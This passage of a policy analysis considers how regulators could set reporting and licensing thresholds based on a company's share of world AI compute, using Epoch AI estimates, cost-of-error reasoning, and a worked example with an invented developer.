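The fraction of results above 10 per cent is the probability that OpenAI exceeded the cut-off. A rough calculation using Epoch AI's input ranges, and treating the 20 million chips sold as exact, puts that probability at about 75 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's share of roughly 8 to 14 per cent. Much of the remaining doubt is about whether the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI disclosed included cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI gives this a one-in-ten chance, and if the figure did include them, OpenAI's share was probably about 8 per cent.

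DeepMind's case is closer. The estimate of its share assumes that 69 per cent of Google's chips were running, whereas a world total of 16 million H100e implies that 80 per cent of all chips were. In May, Epoch AI put Google's operating fleet at around 4 million H100e with a one-quarter delay. DeepMind's estimated 46 per cent of that would be 1.84 million H100e, or 11.5 per cent of the world total instead of 9.9 per cent. Google's fleet grew faster than the world's, which justifies part of the difference, so the best estimate is between 9.9 and 11.5 per cent.

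The larger uncertainty is how Google divides its chips, which a simulation cannot resolve. DeepMind's share of them could be from 32 to 67 per cent, which would give it between 6.8 and 14.3 per cent of 16 million.

The simulation could also repeat an error in its inputs. Epoch AI warns that using a single typical delay before chips enter service hides variation between them. In its extreme example, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest enter service almost immediately. If the stock had tripled to 20 million H100e that year, about 11.1 million would be running, but applying a one-year delay to every chip would give only 6.7 million. A developer with 1.1 million H100e would then appear to have 16 per cent of the total instead of 10 per cent.

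### Who would be above 1, 5 and 10 per cent

The next table compares owners with the 20 million H100e sold. The figures for Microsoft (just under 3.5 million), Amazon (roughly 2.5 million) and Oracle (just over 1 million) are Epoch AI estimates reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). A user counts as clearly above a cut-off only if its whole 90 per cent interval is above that cut-off for all three world totals.

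| Cut-off | Owners clearly above | Owners too close or too poorly documented | Users clearly above | Users too close or too poorly documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX | Individual Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory, SpaceXAI | Developers outside Epoch AI's five |
| 5% | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Oracle | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, Meta's laboratory, SpaceXAI |
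| 10% | Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Meta | None | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory |

With a cut-off of 1 per cent, the difficulty is finding every company that exceeds it, since the known ones are far above the line. Epoch AI groups Chinese buyers together, so its data don't show which of them hold 200,000 H100e. Smaller Western cloud companies are less of a problem. CoreWeave has cited an estimate, which Epoch AI repeats, that it is larger than the next 15 specialist AI clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of computing power, at most four of them could exceed 1 per cent.

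With a cut-off of 10 per cent, or 2 million H100e, the regulator knows the main candidates but cannot tell whether four of the five developers are above or below it. Meta's holdings as an owner could be between 1.87 and 2.84 million H100e. Network World gives no interval for Amazon, but an error as large as Meta's would put Amazon's holdings just above the cut-off.

Legislators could reduce these disputes by setting the cut-off in a wide gap between companies' shares. A cut-off of 7.5 per cent for owners, or 1.5 million H100e, would be well above Oracle's holding and well below Meta's. Among users, there is no such gap above SpaceXAI. Gaps also close as companies grow, and a company just above the cut-off could complain that legislators had chosen it to target that company.

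### The cost of each mistake

How sure a regulator should be depends on what a mistake costs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works this out for a different decision, whether to release a model after safety tests, but the same reasoning applies here. Let p be the probability that a company is above the line, and L the cost of missing such a company divided by the cost of wrongly including one below it. Imposing the duty has the lower expected cost when:

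p > 1 ÷ (1 + L)

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a wrong inclusion, the regulator should act once the probability that inclusion is correct reaches about 5 per cent. If the two do equal harm, it should wait for 50 per cent. If a wrong inclusion does four times as much harm as a miss, it should wait for 80 per cent.

A needless licence can cost a company far more than a needless report. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take each company about 333 hours a year, or roughly $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. If 200,000 H100s stand idle for 30 days while a company waits for a licence, the loss is $288 million at a rental value of $2 an hour per chip, more than 4,000 times as much.

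Under the formula, a regulator may still require a licence from a company that is probably below the threshold. In the paper's example, releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay. A regulator using this ratio would require a licence from any company with at least a 1 per cent chance of being above the threshold.

Having a large share of world compute is different from having a dangerous model. A developer with 10.1 per cent of world compute is about as dangerous as one with 9.9 per cent, so failing to identify the first as above a 10 per cent threshold does little more harm than setting the threshold slightly higher. This holds only if the missed company still has to report and the regulator can examine its models. Without those safeguards, a high standard of proof for licensing would be much harder to defend.

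For training compute, Heim and Koessler would attach less burdensome and less definitive duties to cruder measures, and set higher thresholds for stricter duties. They compare compute thresholds with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the risk in detail.

For shares of world compute, this supports a reporting line of about 1 per cent. The regulator could send the form to any company with at least a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it. The licensing line could be 5 per cent, and a company would need a licence only if its audited share was above that line by more than the margin of error. If audits were accurate to within 10 per cent of the measured share, the requirement would apply from a measured share of about 5.6 per cent. These numbers are illustrations.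 The cost argument supports setting the reporting line well below the licensing line and requiring stronger evidence for licensing, but it cannot fix either line exactly.

### Six ways to reduce mistakes

An official world total, published on a fixed date, would let every company calculate its own share. If the regulator declared a total of 16 million H100e, the 10 per cent line would be 1.6 million. The total could still be wrong, but the error would move the line equally for everyone. However, early totals, such as the 15 million that The Decoder reported in January 2026, need correcting. The regulator could apply corrections only to future years, which would give companies certainty but leave known mistakes in force.

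An absolute floor of 200,000 H100e, applied regardless of a company's share of world compute, would keep powerful developers covered even if all their rivals grew equally fast. But like any fixed threshold, it would cover more companies as the world stock grew. If that stock reached 138 million H100e by the end of 2027, as the earlier growth rates imply, 200,000 would be 0.14 per cent of it, and up to 689 companies could exceed the floor.

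Averaging a company's share of world compute over several quarters stops one large delivery from changing its status. The regulator has to average the quarterly shares rather than average the company's chips and divide by the year-end world total. If a company and the world both triple their compute in a year, the company's average holding over the last four quarter-ends is only 69 per cent of its latest one, so the second method would make its share almost a third too small. Averaging also delays duties for fast-growing companies, and it does not correct an error that recurs every quarter, such as a wrong guess about DeepMind's part of Google's compute.

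With separate entry and exit lines, a company might take on duties at 1 per cent of world compute and lose them only below 0.7 per cent. Small measurement errors would then rarely switch its duties on and off. However, two companies with 0.8 per cent could have different duties if only one had previously reached 1 per cent. Growth in world compute also limits the stability the band provides. If world compute triples each year, a company that buys nothing falls from 1 to 0.7 per cent in under four months.

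A rebuttable presumption would let the regulator act on its own estimate unless the company proved it wrong, as the European Commission did with Zalando's user count. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the records, but the company has no reason to correct an estimate that is too low. The regulator would therefore have to start with high estimates and audit some of the companies that don't challenge them. It should also limit challenges to the company's own chips, since no company can prove what the rest of the world holds. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a regulator sees uncertain evidence and AI providers decide how to respond to its requirements.

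Adding affiliates together stops a group from dividing its compute among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Five subsidiaries with 0.9 per cent each would count as one group with 4.5 per cent. The rule also matters for acquisitions. SpaceX bought the developer Cursor in 2026, and Epoch AI expects to count Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's while subtracting what SpaceX rents to others. Joint ventures are harder to handle, because a site divided equally among four partners would be left out if only majority owners counted, and counted four times if every partner's total included the whole site.

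### A combined rule over two years

The following example rule uses all six. Every six months, the regulator publishes an official total of operating compute. It also counts the chips that each corporate group controls, and the group may challenge that count. Groups must report if they have more than 1 per cent of the total or more than 200,000 H100e. They need a licence once the average of their last two shares exceeds 5 per cent, and they keep needing one until that average falls below 4 per cent.

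Calder, an invented developer, starts with 640,000 H100e. Its compute grows by a factor of 4 in 2026 and 2.5 in 2027, while world compute triples each year.

| Date | World total (H100e) | Calder (H100e) | Share | Average of last two shares | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.0 million | 0.64 million | 4.0% | None yet | Report |
| June 2026 | 27.7 million | 1.28 million | 4.6% | 4.3% | Report |
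| December 2026 | 48.0 million | 2.56 million | 5.3% | 4.98% | Report |
| June 2027 | 83.1 million | 4.05 million | 4.9% | 5.1% | Report and licence |
| December 2027 | 144.0 million | 6.40 million | 4.4% | 4.7% | Report and licence |

Calder first needs a licence in June 2027, when its share is already falling. Averaging delays the duty by six months, and the lower exit line then keeps it in place. With neither provision, Calder would have needed a licence in December 2026 and stopped needing one six months later.

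A small correction could also reverse the June 2027 result. If Calder proved that 3 per cent of the chips counted at both dates were out of service, its average would fall to 4.95 per cent and it would not need a licence. If audits were accurate to within 10 per cent and the law also required the whole range of error around the estimate to be above 5 per cent, Calder would never need a licence. Yet the largest training run it could complete in 90 days would have grown from about 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

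### A fixed number revised every year

A simpler law could set the licensing line at 800,000 H100e for 2026, which is 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, and revise it each January. Calder would cross that line around the end of February 2026, 16 months before the combined rule applied. If the regulator kept the same percentage, the line would rise to 2.4 million in January 2027, still below Calder's holding, and to 7.2 million in January 2028, when Calder would no longer be above it.

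Calder could predict from its own purchase plans alone when it would reach the threshold. Under the combined rule, it would also have to forecast everyone else's purchases, and it would learn the official total only after the date on which that total applied.

The fixed threshold of 800,000 H100e becomes stricter during the year as world compute grows. By December 2026, it would be only 1.7 per cent of world compute, so as many as 59 companies could be above it, compared with 19 for a threshold of 5 per cent. Quarterly increases announced in advance, like those in the AI Diffusion Rule, would reduce this effect if the forecast of world compute was accurate.

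The regulator also has to carry out the annual revision. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act provides for updates to its training threshold but has no automatic formula for them, and the Commission has so far not changed the number. A statute could set a deadline and a default increase that applies if the regulator misses it. Reviewers could still depart from the default because of factors that a share formula leaves out. Heim and Koessler mention two such factors: the number and capacity of malicious users, and how well society can withstand attacks and failures.

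A fixed number is better for licensing when legislators are concerned about what a developer can build and chip production is predictable a year ahead. It is also better when the world total is too uncertain to defend in court, because companies need only count their own chips. A share of world compute is more useful when the concern is one company's dominance, or when production changes too suddenly for an annual review. In 2023, when quarterly chip sales grew about sixfold, a number set in January could have covered far more companies by December than legislators intended.
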